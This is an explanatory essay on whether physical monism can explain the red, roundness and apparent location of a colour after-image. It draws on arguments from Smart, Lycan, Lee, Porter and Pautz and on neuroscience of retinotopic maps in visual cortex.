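# Can physical monism account for the red, shape and location found in experience?

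## What is physical monism, and what does it have to explain?

Physical monism is the view that there is only one kind of reality, the one physics describes. Most philosophers of mind call it physicalism or materialism. Applied to the mind, it means that pains, thoughts and visual experiences belong to the same reality as rocks, electric currents and living cells, however different they may seem to the person who has them. It has more supporters among philosophers than any rival view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003), in its 2025 revision, cites a 2020 survey in which 51 per cent accepted or leaned towards materialism about the mind, 22 per cent towards dualism and 8 per cent towards panpsychism. Panpsychism is roughly the view that the things physics describes are, fundamentally, partly or wholly mental.

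Much of the resistance comes from the qualities that experience seems to contain. One small visual effect is enough to show the difficulty.

### A reddish patch on a white wall

A person stares at a bright green disc for about half a minute and then turns to a white wall. A round, reddish patch, called an after-image, appears to be on the wall and fades after some seconds. Byrne and Hilbert (2003) discuss almost exactly this case in *Color realism and color science*. Nothing in the person's surroundings is red and circular, and Byrne and Hilbert take for granted that nothing in the brain is either.

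While the person stares, the cone cells in the retina that respond most to the green light lose sensitivity. The white wall then stimulates all the cones, but the others respond more strongly, so the eye sends the brain a signal similar to the one a pinkish surface would produce. Activity in the visual areas of the brain follows, and the person sees the patch.

Researchers still disagree about how much of this happens in the eye. Witzel (2025), in *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages*, found that a model of adaptation in the cones closely predicted the colours people saw. Zaidi (2012), in *Neural Locus of Color Afterimages*, reported that retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the eye, fire a rebound response when the stimulus stops, and this probably helps the image to last. On the other side, Zeki, Cheadle, Pepper and colleagues (2017), in *The Constancy of Colored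 After-Images*, found that the after-image's colour depends on the light from the patch's surroundings as well as from the patch, and Dong, Holm and Bao (2017), in *Cortical mechanisms for afterimage formation*, tested whether the retina could be the only source. The philosophical puzzle survives either way, since on no account does any part of the wall turn red. ("Reddish" is the right word, incidentally. Witzel's participants called the after-image of green pink or purple, not red.)

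The case is useful because it leaves no obvious place for the colour. When someone looks at a tomato, we can say that the red is on the tomato.

### One kind of reality or two

Monism is the claim that there is only one fundamental kind of thing, which need not be physical. Idealists, for example, are monists who think that matter is fundamentally mental. Physical monists think the one kind is physical, so a complete physical account of the person, the wall and the light would leave nothing out, not even the red.

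Dualists hold that the mental and the physical are fundamentally different kinds. René Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher whose version is still the usual starting point, thought the mind was a substance, meaning a thing that can exist by itself. On his view, the after-image occurs in an immaterial mind that interacts with a brain. Many recent dualists are property dualists, who don't believe in an immaterial mind. They hold that a person is a physical organism that has physical properties, such as nerve cells firing at certain rates, and also the non-physical property of experiencing something red.

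The phrase "the reality physics describes" could refer to today's physics or to a final, complete physics. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel pointed out that today's physics is incomplete, so physical monism is false if it claims that today's physics covers everything. If it claims that the final physics will cover everything, nobody knows what it rules out, because the final physics might include minds among its basic ingredients. Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, takes "physics" to mean a completed physics that is roughly continuous with today's and does not treat consciousness as fundamental. This is a stipulation, but without something like it, physical monists and their opponents have little to disagree about.

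Physical monists also do not expect to find every property in a physics textbook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) borrows an illustration from the philosopher David Lewis. A picture printed in dots may be symmetrical or cluttered, yet it consists only of dots and gaps, and two pictures cannot differ in symmetry unless their dots differ somewhere. Physical monists think experience is related to the physical facts in roughly this way. However, some dualists also accept that experience could not vary without a physical difference, and still consider experience distinct from the physical. Physical monists therefore usually make a stronger claim, for instance that the experience is the brain state.

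A brain state here means the neural condition or process that occurs when a given experience occurs. For the after-image, it is whatever goes on in the person's visual system while the reddish patch appears. This definition leaves open whether the experience is that activity or merely accompanies it.

### What the experience contains

A phenomenal property is a property present in experience as the person has it. The after-image has at least three: its red, its roundness and its apparent place on the wall. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, uses the term in a slightly but importantly different way, for the properties that characterise what it is like to be in a mental state. Those properties belong to the state or the person, not to the after-image.

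An intrinsic property is one that a thing has in itself, whatever else exists and however it acts on other things. A structural property consists in arrangement, relations or causal role. The after-image's position to the left of the light switch is structural, and so is its tendency to make the person say "that's reddish". The red itself seems intrinsic, because we naturally suppose that the patch could be just that shade with nothing else in view. The brain state, as a physiologist describes it, looks entirely structural, since the description covers the number of cells, their connections, the pattern in which they fire, and their effects on speech and eye movement.

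Both halves of that contrast can be disputed. Colours also stand in relations to one another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997) treats a colour's place in the network of similarities and differences as an important fact that any theory has to explain. Chalmers deliberately leaves intrinsicness out of his definition. Roundness is also hard to classify. A disc would still be round if nothing else existed, but its roundness consists in every point on its edge being the same distance from its centre, which is a matter of arrangement.

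Chalmers argues that physical accounts explain at most structure and function, and that explaining these is not enough to explain consciousness, so physical accounts cannot explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on physicalism reports a doubt about the first premise. Physicists seem to tell us plenty about mass, energy and electrons, and it is not clear that we could restate all of it in purely mathematical and causal terms.

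### Three things that share the word "red"

Surface colour is the colour of a physical object, and it depends on how the object reflects or emits light. A tomato keeps its surface colour when nobody is looking. In the example, the disc is green and the wall is white, so nothing relevant has a red surface colour.

There is also the red present in the experience. Witzel's participants were attending to this sort of colour when they looked at a grey area, saw an after-image in it, and picked the nearest match from nine coloured segments around it. Their answers were orderly enough for a model to predict, so they were not noise.

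Having an experience of red is different from being red. It is a property of a person, or of an event in the person, and its bearer need not be red. Byrne and Hilbert compare the experience to the word "red", which refers to a colour without having it. They suspect that confusing the colour with the experience of it is one of the main reasons why so many textbooks put colour in the mind. A typical textbook defines hue as an attribute of visual sensations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on colour gives three possible meanings for such definitions: sensations have the attribute, it is presented in them, or they represent objects as having it. Only the first meaning requires a sensation of red to be red itself.

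Physical monists have little trouble explaining surface colour, since reflecting light in a certain way is a physical property. They can also begin to explain the property of having an experience by saying that a person has it in virtue of being in a certain brain state. The red present in experience is harder to explain, but some physical monists deny that it is anything further. Byrne and Hilbert hold that the only property of being red is a type of reflectance, and that the after-image is an illusion in which a white wall looks to have that property. So the threefold division describes how things seem, but it does not by itself show that experience contains an extra colour that physics must explain.

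### Why dualism loses its appeal

Dualism could account for the red quite easily, as a feature of a non-physical mind or a non-physical feature of a person. Many philosophers still reject dualism, partly because experience depends so closely on the brain. Mørch's evidence for this includes Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker whose character changed after a metal rod went through his brain, as well as anaesthetics, LSD, electrical stimulation and brain scans. The after-image is a modest example of the same dependence, because staring at a yellow disc instead of a green one makes the cones adapt differently, and the patch on the wall then looks purple.

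A dualist can accept every one of these correlations and explain them by basic laws that link brain states to experiences. The argument for monism therefore comes down to simplicity, since monism needs only one thing instead of two and no extra laws. The philosopher Herbert Feigl called the extra laws "nomological danglers" because they hang off the body of physical law without being part of it. Simplicity is an advantage only if the theory can accommodate the data, which include the reddish patch. Physical monists can add that life and disease once seemed to need special non-physical explanations and turned out not to. That record is encouraging, but it consists mostly of explanations of what things do, and it is less obvious that the red is something that anything does.

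The more influential argument concerns causes. Suppose the person says aloud, "There's a reddish patch." Muscles moved the air, nerves moved the muscles, and activity in the brain drove the nerves, following signals from the retina. Physiologists have found no gap in such sequences where something non-physical has to step in. Mørch sets out the reasoning from three premises:

1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. (Philosophers call this the causal closure of the physical. It allows for random events with no cause.)
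2. Experiences have physical effects, such as the person's remark.
3. Those effects do not have more than one sufficient cause.

If all three are true, the experience must itself be physical.

This argument differs from Elisabeth of Bohemia's objection to Descartes. She asked how an immaterial mind could interact with a body, a question that has most force for someone who thinks that all causes push. If causation is just one kind of event regularly following another, mind and matter could interact. Papineau, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, stresses how recent the modern argument is. From Newton's time into the twentieth century, scientists were willing to allow chemical, magnetic, vital and even mental forces. Most of them rejected separate mental forces only in the middle of the twentieth century, when they understood in detail how nerve cells work electrically and chemically.

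So closure rests on an induction, and nobody has traced every event in a brain. Physiology supports closure better than the conservation of energy, which some philosophers cite. That law applies to isolated systems, and a dualist who believes in interaction will deny that the body is one. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dualism notes that the philosopher Alin Cucu recently claimed to have found critical events in neurons that lack a sufficient physical explanation, and says that the claim needs further investigation. For now, the induction looks strong.

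Dualists who accept closure have uncomfortable options. One is epiphenomenalism, the view that the brain produces experiences but experiences have no physical effects. The red would then play no part in the person's saying "reddish", and the person would have said it even if there had been no red. William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, objected that useless experiences would have had no reason to evolve. Frank Jackson replied that evolution produces many by-products, such as the heaviness of a polar bear's warm coat. But it is hard to have a thick, warm coat that weighs nothing, whereas on the dualist's account nothing in the brain's physical workings explains why experience accompanies them.

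The other option is overdetermination, on which the brain state and the experience are each sufficient to produce the remark. Eugene Mills, who defends this view, points out that a sufficient cause need not explain every feature of its effect. A rock can be sufficient to break a window without explaining why this is the third window to break in the house this year. But being the third is a relational feature of the breakage. The experience would need to contribute to the remark's intrinsic features, and closure seems to leave nothing for it to contribute to them.

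The causal argument gives a reason to think the experience is one of the physical causes of behaviour, but it does not show how anything physical could have the character that the experience has. Papineau accepts the argument, yet concedes that everyone, himself included, finds it almost impossible to believe that a feeling is neural activity. The argument also may not rule out a physical cause with an inner nature that physics does not describe.

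### The answers on offer

Physical monists must therefore say that the experience of the person looking at the wall is nothing more than a brain state. Yet the experience presents something red, round and on the wall, and the brain state appears to be none of these. If two things are really one, they must share all their properties. Some philosophers answer that there is no red thing, because the experience misrepresents the wall as having a red patch. Identity theorists reply that the experience is the brain state, and that it seems to be something else only because people have two very different ways of thinking about it. Emergentists say that red belongs to a large-scale process in the brain but to none of its parts, either because of how the parts are arranged or because of a further basic law. Russellian monists think that physics describes only structure, and that experienced red is,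 or comes from, what some of the matter in the brain is in itself. Neutral monists hold that the basic elements are neither mental nor physical, and that the same element can count as part of a mind or part of the physical world depending on how it is grouped with others.

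## Why do red, shape and location seem to contradict what brains are like?

The usual objection to treating the experience of the reddish patch as a brain state relies on Leibniz's law, as philosophers call the rule that things which are really one share all their properties. Allan (2016), in *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, writes it in symbols:

x = y → (F)(Fx ↔ Fy)

If x and y are the same thing, they have all the same properties. So if one has a property the other lacks, they are two different things. For example, if the burglar had a tattoo last night and the suspect didn't, the suspect is not the burglar.

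### The argument from Leibniz's law

For the after-image, the argument runs:

1. The after-image is red and round.
2. No brain state is red and round.
3. If the after-image were a brain state, the two would have all their properties in common.
4. Therefore, the after-image is not a brain state.

This argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If the after-image were a brain state, that brain state would be red and round, because the after-image is. But by premise 2, no brain state is red and round.

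Few philosophers want to give up Leibniz's law, but people do misuse it, usually by applying it to what somebody knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* gives the example of a professor of anatomy who is also dean of the medical school. A visitor may know that the professor hiccups in lectures without knowing that the dean does, even though they are the same person. Similarly, the fact that people can describe their after-images while knowing nothing about brains doesn't count against the identity theory. But the argument above relies only on a thing's colour and shape, which don't seem to depend on what anybody knows about it.

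Premise 2 has seemed so safe that denying it is treated as enough to refute a theory. In *Identity Theories*, Place discusses the psychologist E. G. Boring, who held an early version of the identity theory in the 1930s. Boring's other views apparently committed him to brain events that are literally green, high-pitched, sour or putrid. Place, one of the founders of the modern identity theory, thought any philosopher would take this consequence as an immediate reductio ad absurdum.

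However, this conclusion concerns only the after-image, which physical monists need not identify with anything. In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1959) considered the objection that a surgeon would find nothing yellowy-orange in the brain of someone who has a yellowy-orange after-image. He replied that he was identifying a brain process with the experience of having the after-image, and that this experience is not yellowy-orange. To answer Smart, the objector has to show that the coloured thing is part of the experience.

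### Bertie's green after-image

William Lycan's version of the argument, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000), includes that further step. A red flash bulb goes off, and a man called Bertie sees a green after-image. Slightly reworded, the argument is:

1. Bertie is experiencing a green thing.
2. Nothing outside his head is both physical and green.
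3. Nothing inside his head is both physical and green.
4. If the green thing is physical, it is either outside his head or inside it.
5. So the green thing is not physical.
6. So Bertie's experience contains something non-physical.
7. So Bertie's experience is not physical, or at least not entirely.

Lycan calls the argument valid and says that its premises are hard to deny. Step 5 follows from premises 2, 3 and 4, which leave no place where a physical green thing could be. Step 6 follows only if "experiencing a green thing" in premise 1 means that the thing is part of the experience. We don't always talk that way, since a person who looks at a tomato experiences it, but on most views the tomato isn't part of her experience. With an after-image, it is less clear where else the green could be. If we accept this reading of premise 1, step 6 follows, and step 7 adds only that a thing with a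 non-physical part is not wholly physical.

Premise 2 just describes the case. Premise 4 is a little more open to doubt than it looks, because not everything physical has a definite place. An economy arguably consists of only physical things, and it would be silly to ask exactly where its edges are. But a green blob does seem to have edges, so it would be odd to say the same of it.

Premise 3 seems plausible partly because Bertie's after-image is green. Lycan jokes that a person with something green in his brain is probably in big trouble. If the after-image had been red, the premise would have been false, because a head is full of blood. In *A Theory of Sense-Data*, Lee (2024) says that this blood is obviously not what someone is presented with when he hallucinates a red tomato. That seems right, so the premise should be that nothing physical in Bertie's head both has the colour and is the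 thing he is experiencing.

The argument depends mostly on premise 1, and on whether it means that an actual green thing exists. Lycan thinks the premise is true only in the way that "There is a god whom the Greeks worshipped" is true. The premise rests on an assumption called the Phenomenal Principle, which says that if something appears to a person to have a property, then she is aware of something that really has it. Philosophers who accepted this principle called these things sense-data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense Data* describes the classical conception, on which a sense-datum has the very colour and shape present in the experience, and only one person can be aware of it. Hardly anyone now believes in sense-data. Lee reports that the sense-datum theory was among the least popular views in the 2020 survey of philosophers.

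Yet there is a respectable argument for something close to premise 1, and Lee finds it compelling. When a person sees a tomato, she is presented with some particular thing. For any such experience, there could be a hallucination that is exactly the same for the person who has it. Two experiences that are exactly alike for the person having them are presumably the same kind of event, so the hallucination must also present her with some particular thing, which can't be a tomato because no tomato is there. Every step can be disputed. Some philosophers say that experience presents us with general properties and not particular things, and others deny that a hallucination could be exactly like seeing. But each denial has drawbacks, which helps to explain why philosophers keep returning to premise 1 even though the theory that went with it has lost nearly all its supporters.

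### How each property fails to match

The red, the roundness and the place on the wall each raise a different problem, though it is easy to treat them alike, as if the brain state simply lacked all three.

A living brain is pinkish, which is close to the colour of the patch that people report seeing after they stare at a green disc. But the match is an accident and doesn't help anyone's case. If the disc had been another colour, the patch would have changed colour and the tissue would not. A brain state is also a process in the tissue, and it is unclear whether a process such as the firing of cells has a surface colour. Allan notes that people who make this objection call it "either meaningless or false" to say that a brain state is red. Calling it false implies that the brain state fails a clear standard for being red, whereas if it is meaningless, the trouble may lie in our present rules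 for using the words. Smart replied to a similar objection that we could add new rules.

Shape is more promising than red, because neural activity has a shape. The active cells occupy some region of the brain, and that region could be round. (Parts of the visual system contain maps of the visual field, though distorted ones.) The brain state therefore has a property of the right general kind, and the only question is whether it has the right shape. "Round" also has a clearer meaning than "red". Allan observes that roundness is not strictly a phenomenal property, since we also apply "round" directly to coins and wheels.

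Some philosophers find the opposite mismatch, in which the brain state has a shape and the experience has none. McGinn, in *Consciousness and Space*, says that a visual experience of red has no particular shape or size, and that it makes no clear sense to ask how many centimetres separate it from an experience of a whistling sound. This version is much easier to answer. The experience does not *seem* to have a shape, but it doesn't follow that it seems to have none, let alone that it has none. If the experience is a brain process and that process is circular, then by Leibniz's law the experience is circular too, though perhaps only a neuroscientist could know it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the identity theory remarks. Even Lee, who thinks that we are directly aware of sense-data and that they have all the properties they appear to have, denies that all their properties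 are apparent.

A brain state also has a place. It is inside the skull, while the patch seems to be on the wall, several feet away. But the person knows that nothing is on the wall. Her experience contains an *apparent* place, and something inside the skull can concern a place outside it, as a map in a drawer shows where Paris is. Ross, in *Perceived Colors and Perceived Locations*, separates two meanings of "mental location". One is a position in a mental space separate from physical space, and the other is a neural event that represents a position in the outside world. Only the first would help the dualist, and even that may be compatible with physical monism, because a thing can have positions in two spaces at once. Lee gives the example of a chess piece. If someone carries the board into the next room, the piece is in a new physical place but still on the same square. He argues that a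 sense-datum could similarly be at a certain point in the visual field and also in the head.

The person can say that the patch only seems to be on the wall, and nobody feels that she has left anything out. If she says that the patch only seems to be red, many people feel that she has left something out, because the red seems to be present in the appearance itself. Much of the disagreement between physical monists and their critics is about whether this feeling is correct. If apparent red is like apparent location, an appearance of red doesn't require anything to be red.

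### When is it a contradiction?

Two statements contradict each other only if together they imply that the same thing both has and lacks the same property in the same respect. The same person can be tall for a child and short for a basketball player, because the standards of height differ. To derive a contradiction from the after-image, the critic has to show that a physical monist is committed to two statements that contradict each other in this sense.

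The statements may be about different things. They could be about the patch, the experience of the patch, or the brain state, and physical monism implies only that the experience is the brain state. Allan thinks the everyday phrase "a red sensation", which means a sensation of redness, hides this distinction. We do not see our sensations, and we have no second set of colour receptors to detect their colour. Byrne and Hilbert hold that an experience of red is no more red than the word "red" is. If they are right, the experience and the brain state do not conflict, since neither is red.

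A critic can answer that denying that sensations are red only moves the red somewhere else. If the sensation isn't red, something else has to be, or it is unclear how a sensation of redness differs from a sensation of greenness. Allan himself, after rejecting red sensations, calls the qualities of experience a major stumbling block for the identity theory.

It may not be the same property either. Lee uses the word "red" for the colour of tomatoes and adds a star, "red★", for the quality that characterises the experience of seeing them. The star marks roughly the distinction between surface colour and the red present in experience. With this distinction we can check what happens to the argument from Leibniz's law:

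- If "red" means surface colour all the way through, it is true (give or take some blood vessels) that no brain state is red. But the after-image is not red either, because it isn't a surface and reflects no light.
- If "red" means the red present in experience all the way through, the after-image is red, or at least it is very tempting to say so. But nobody has yet shown that no brain state is red in *that* sense.
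- If "red" changes its meaning halfway, both premises come out true and the conclusion does not follow.

This is a fallacy of equivocation, and probably the most common way the argument goes wrong. The same equivocation could occur with "round", since Lee puts a star on "circular" too. The critic can avoid the fallacy by using the second reading and finding a separate reason to think that no brain state has the red present in experience.

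The obvious reason is that a brain doesn't look red in the right way when a surgeon opens the skull, but looking is the wrong test for the red of experience. Even an ordinary object can be red without looking red to anyone, like a tomato in a closed refrigerator. The difference is much greater for the red of experience. When the surgeon looks at the tissue, the colour in *his* experience depends on the light reaching his eyes from it, so he learns only the surface colour of the patient's brain. Lee compares the case to pain, since no one concludes that a patient isn't in pain just because they can't see it by looking into her head.

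A physical monist might say that the brain state is not red and not-red in the same respect, since it is red as the person has it and not red as the surgeon observes it. This is not yet an explanation, because "red as the person has it" could mean two things. It could mean that the person encounters one neural property in a special way. It could also mean that the brain state has an inner side with properties that the surgeon's instruments miss, which most physical monists want to avoid saying.

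### The dilemma that remains

Clarifying the word "red" removes the formal contradiction but leaves open what the red of experience is. Lee concedes that people may find his starred qualities mysterious. The harder question is whether the brain state has this red.

If the red found in experience is real, physical monism has to include it, because the physical account is supposed to be complete. Physiologists have described brain states in great detail, but red in this sense appears nowhere in their descriptions or in physics. It may be there under another name, as some electrical or chemical property of the cells, but then someone has to say which property it is and why it seems so unlike an electrical or chemical property. Or it may be an extra property, in which case physicists have missed something and physical monism is false. The surgeon's failure to see red proves nothing by itself,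 but physical monists have more reason than other people to worry about it.

Suppose instead that the brain state is not red. If something else is red, it is not on the wall or in the eye, and it seemingly must be non-physical. If nothing is red, the physical monist needs to explain why it seems to the person that there is something red, without treating that seeming as itself red.

The dilemma is much less troublesome for shape and location. If the brain state turned out to be round, we would not have to revise physics, and the brain state does not have to be on the wall.

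The third objection in Smart's paper, which is close to the first half of the dilemma, is that an experience might have irreducibly psychical *properties* even if it is a brain process. Smart thought this the strongest objection he faced. His reply depended on people being able to report that two experiences are alike without being able to say in what respect, and he admitted that he wasn't sure they could. He believed that the philosopher Max Black had first put the objection to him. Block, in *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*, calls it the Property Dualism Argument and counts it among the major arguments for dualism, although he sets out to refute it.

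Byrne (2006), in *Color and the Mind-Body Problem*, doubts that the puzzle is about experience. He imagines a world whose philosophers are untroubled by the mind but cannot see how a tomato made of colourless particles could be red. They have their own dualists, behaviourists and identity theorists, and a scientist who knows every physical fact about tomatoes but still learns something when she first sees one. Byrne argues that if experiences get their qualities from the colours they represent, a good account of colour would leave nothing mysterious in the experience. Many physical monists think they already have such an account for tomatoes, in terms of reflected light. Critics will say that reflectance is the wrong sort of thing to be the red we see, so Byrne's argument works only if the tomato's colour is easier to explain than Bertie's after-image.

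### "Where's the blue?"

Mitchell Porter's *Consciousness* (2010) put the dilemma more bluntly to readers of the discussion site LessWrong, most of whom thought that everything, including consciousness, reduces to physics, mathematics and computation. Porter argued that blueness either exists or doesn't, and that if it exists, even only in experience, then something somewhere is blue. But according to standard physics, the brain contains only particles in changing arrangements. Porter therefore asked, "where's the blue? What is the blue thing?"

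Porter had met three kinds of answer. Some people had faith that the problem would turn out to have a solution, and others shared that faith but were also puzzled. The third group thought they already had the solution, which was that blueness is a pattern of neural firing. When Porter asked them where the blue was in the pattern, they tended to say that blue is how it *feels* to have neurons firing that way. Porter thought this made them property dualists without their realising it. A physiologist can count the ions passing through a cell membrane and calculate how the electric fields develop, but that description doesn't mention feelings. In his view, saying that the firing feels like something therefore adds a new property to the physical ones. His earlier mailing-list post, *The return of the revenge of qualia, part VI* (2005), had defined property dualism as the view that the qualities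 of experience are an aspect of matter that physics does not yet cover.

Porter thought that anyone who wants to avoid dualism has two choices. They can deny that anything is blue, a view he attributed to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, though some readers objected that Dennett denies only that colour is anything simple or private. Or they can say, as Porter did, that some part of physics was about blueness all along.

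The charge of hidden dualism is partly fair. Someone who identifies blue with neural firing and then explains the blue by mentioning a feeling has explained nothing, and has used a word that was not in the physical description. But a new word need not refer to a new property. One reader compared the case to ice. "Ice is turning into vapour" describes the same event as a long statement about molecules breaking their bonds and flying apart, although only the second mentions molecules. An identity theorist can say the same of "this is how blue feels" and "these neurons are firing". Porter's best answer is that once we know what the molecules are doing, we can see why the ice is disappearing, while nobody can yet look at a description of neurons and see why the result should be blue. This difference is real, but it shows only that the identity theorist still has something to explain, which is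 a lesser charge than dualism.

Readers also attacked the question itself. One asked where the chess is in a chess computer, since no part of the machine is a chess thing and yet it plays chess. Porter replied that people can attribute chess to a machine by convention, but no convention makes an experience blue. In the discussion of a later post, *Does functionalism imply dualism?* (2012), he told a critic to explain how patterns of neural excitation are "actually green" or admit that nothing is green at any level of reality. A commenter called bryjnar objected that Porter kept confusing being green with experiencing something green, which Smart and Allan warn against. Another pointed out that the demand applies to everybody, so Porter would also have to show how his own preferred account of consciousness is actually green.

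The objection about sliding is more serious, because Porter's inference from "there is blueness in experience" to "something is blue" is the Phenomenal Principle again. He defended it by saying that appearances are real, so the appearance of an apple exists even if there is no apple. Most of his opponents could agree with that but would deny that an appearance of blue has to be blue.

One way to deny it is to say that the experience misrepresents the scene. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on representational theories describes two others. Adverbialists say that Bertie "senses greenly", meaning that he senses in a certain way, much as a person who dances a waltz dances in a certain way and is not related to a second object, the waltz. Eliminativists say that the greenness Bertie thinks he is experiencing does not exist. The table shows which premise each main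 answer rejects.

| Answer | Premise rejected in the argument from Leibniz's law | Premise rejected in the argument about Bertie |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism with sense-data | None | None |
| The experience misrepresents the scene | 1: no actual thing is the red, round after-image | 1, if it means an actual green thing |
| Adverbialism | 1: there is a way of sensing and no after-image | 1: Bertie senses greenly |
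| Eliminativism | 1: neither the thing nor its colour exists | 1, for the same reason |
| Identity theory, as Smart holds it | 1: only the experience exists, and it is not red | 1: having a green after-image involves no green thing |
| Identity theory, with the red of experience as a neural property | 2, if "red" means the red of experience | 3, if "green" means the green of experience |
| Weak emergence | 2: the whole process is red although its parts are not | 3: the whole process is green |
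| Strong emergence | 2: a further basic law makes the process red | 3: the process is green, though physics alone does not make it so |
| Russellian monism | 2: red is what some brain matter is in itself | 3: the same holds for green |
| Neutral monism | 2, if the red element also belongs to the group that makes up the brain | 3, for the same reason; also the assumption that the green thing is physical or non-physical in itself |

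## Does anything in the brain have the colour, shape or place we experience?

Philosophers usually think it is obvious that no brain state is red and round, so they don't check. Neuroscientists have more or less checked by studying for decades how the brain responds to coloured shapes. Some of their findings, especially about shape, raise problems for the premise.

### A map at the back of the brain

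Most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in a region at the back of the head called primary visual cortex, or V1. Each cell there responds to light from one small part of the visual field, which is everything a person can see without moving her eyes. Neighbouring cells generally respond to neighbouring parts of the field, so V1 contains a map of it. Neuroscientists call this map retinotopic because it preserves the layout of the retina.

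To find the map in people, researchers show them rotating wedges and expanding rings while a scanner records which parts of the cortex respond. The wedges give the direction from the centre of gaze and the rings give the distance. Mapping studies typically stop about 20 degrees from the centre, but the researchers in *Retinotopic remapping of the visual system in deaf adults* followed the map out to 72 degrees. (A thumb at arm's length is about two degrees wide.)

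The most vivid evidence comes from a 1982 experiment in which the neuroscientist Roger Tootell and his colleagues gave macaques radioactive deoxyglucose, a sugar that active cells take up like ordinary glucose but cannot fully break down, so it builds up inside them. They showed the anaesthetised animals a flickering pattern of rings and spokes, like a dartboard. They then killed the animals, flattened the visual cortex, sliced it thinly and laid the slices on film, which darkened where the cells had been most active. The pattern on the film was distorted, with the rings turned into roughly parallel bands and the spokes into bands crossing them, but it was still easy to recognise as the one the monkeys had been shown.

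Oishi, Berezovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Metabolic organization of macaque visual cortex reflects visual field topography*, linked energy use in macaque visual cortex to the same kind of map. Monkey results don't carry over to people in every detail. *The retrocalcarine sulcus maps different retinotopic representations in macaques and humans* reports that one fold of visual cortex maps the visual field differently in the two species. But both species have the map, so something in the brain does resemble the layout of what a person sees.

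### How large is the after-image on the cortex?

V1 devotes far more tissue to the centre of the visual field than to the edges. The standard formula for people comes from Jonathan Horton and William Hoyt, who in 1991 compared patients' blind areas with the damage visible on their brain scans:

M = 17.3 / (E + 0.75)

Here E is the distance from the centre of gaze in degrees, and M is the magnification, in millimetres of cortex per degree. At the exact centre M is about 23, and at ten degrees out it is about 1.6. Because M changes across any patch of finite size, we have to add it up from the patch's inner edge, E₁, to its outer edge, E₂:

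width on the cortex = 17.3 × ln[(E₂ + 0.75) / (E₁ + 0.75)]

Suppose the green disc was two degrees wide and the person stared at its middle. The after-image then extends one degree to each side of the centre of gaze. Each side takes up 17.3 × ln(1.75 / 0.75), or about 14.7 millimetres of cortex, for a total of 29 millimetres. If she stared instead at a spot ten degrees from the disc's middle, the after-image runs from nine degrees to eleven and takes up 17.3 × ln(11.75 / 9.75), or about 3.2 millimetres. The cortical patch is nine times as wide in the first case, but she doesn't see a disc nine times as wide.

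The 29 millimetres are also split between the two hemispheres. Some nerve fibres from each eye cross over on the way to the brain, so each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite side of the centre of gaze. The left half of a disc at the centre of gaze therefore activates the right hemisphere, and the right half activates the left, with a gap between the two active areas. Fibres connect the hemispheres, but no single disc-shaped patch of V1 corresponds to the disc that the person sees.

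A common model of the map represents positions in the visual field (z) and on the flattened cortex (w) as complex numbers, which combine two coordinates into one number. It relates them by w = 17.3 × ln(z + 0.75). On this model, each half of the central disc maps to a roughly lens-shaped patch, about 15 millimetres wide and 32 long, rather than a neat half-circle. The disc at ten degrees maps to an almost circular patch. So one after-image involves a nearly round patch of active cortex and the other involves two lens-shaped patches, yet both look round. These are the shapes on flattened cortex, but in the head V1 lines a deep groove. The monkey scans in *Functional ultrasound imaging of deep visual cortex in awake nonhuman primates* show responses to the upper visual field on the groove's lower bank and responses to the lower field on its upper bank.

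A brain state has a shape, and occasionally it matches the one we experience, but the shape of the activity changes while the experienced roundness stays the same. This seems a better reason than incredulity for denying that the brain state has the shape found in experience.

Size is less clear-cut. An after-image looks larger on a distant wall than on a near one, even though the adapted patch of retina hasn't changed. Irene Sperandio, Philippe Chouinard and Melvyn Goodale (2012) scanned people as they viewed after-images at different distances, and found that the spread of activity in V1 followed the size people experienced rather than the size on the retina. The formula therefore gives only a baseline for how far the activity spreads.

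### Does "round" belong in a description of the brain?

In *An Argument against Papineau's Qualitative View of Sensory Experience*, the philosopher Adam Pautz (2023) argues that the mismatch in shape would remain whatever the cortex looked like. He says that a correct definition of the experience of seeing an orange move slowly to the right must use words like "round" and "moving to the right". A full definition of a neural state, however, need only specify which types of neurons fire, and when, in what direction and how intensely. He concludes, by Leibniz's law, that having the experience is more than being in the neural state.

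Pautz adds that there is nothing like an object moving to the right in the brain. This needs a slight qualification, because activity does move across the map in V1, although not to the right. As the orange drifts across the centre of gaze, activity travels towards the back of the right hemisphere, passes to the left hemisphere and travels forwards. This still supports Pautz's point, since the person does not experience the orange moving backwards and then forwards.

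His argument depends much more on the claim that spatial words belong in the definition. Papineau denies this, holding that the experience is a neural state and that nothing essential to it is spatial in the way an orange is. Pautz replies that people would then be badly wrong about what their own experience is like. Intuition supports him, but it is an intuition about how the experience seems, and identity theorists already expect experiences to seem unlike what they are.

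Pessoa (2019), in *How to Measure a Quale*, proposes that experienced colours are real physical or chemical qualities on a screen elsewhere in the brain, perhaps in the thalamus, a relay station near its centre. If the screen held information as densely as the retina does, it would measure roughly 4.0 by 2.7 centimetres. Pessoa also estimates a width of 4.8 centimetres by assigning one cell, 0.004 millimetres wide, to each sixtieth of a degree across a 200-degree visual field. The two estimates agree fairly well, but nobody has found such a screen. Pessoa also allows that the image on it might be convoluted instead of laid out as we experience it, in which case it would match the shapes we experience no better than the image in V1 does.

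### Flashes from an electrode

Location is easier to test because surgeons can activate one place on the map directly. In 1968 the physiologist Giles Brindley and the neurosurgeon Walpole Lewin described a blind woman of 52 who had eighty electrodes on the surface of her right visual cortex. When they passed a weak current through a single electrode, she often saw one tiny spot of white light at a fixed point in the left half of her visual field, the half that the right hemisphere maps. The spots moved when she moved her eyes.

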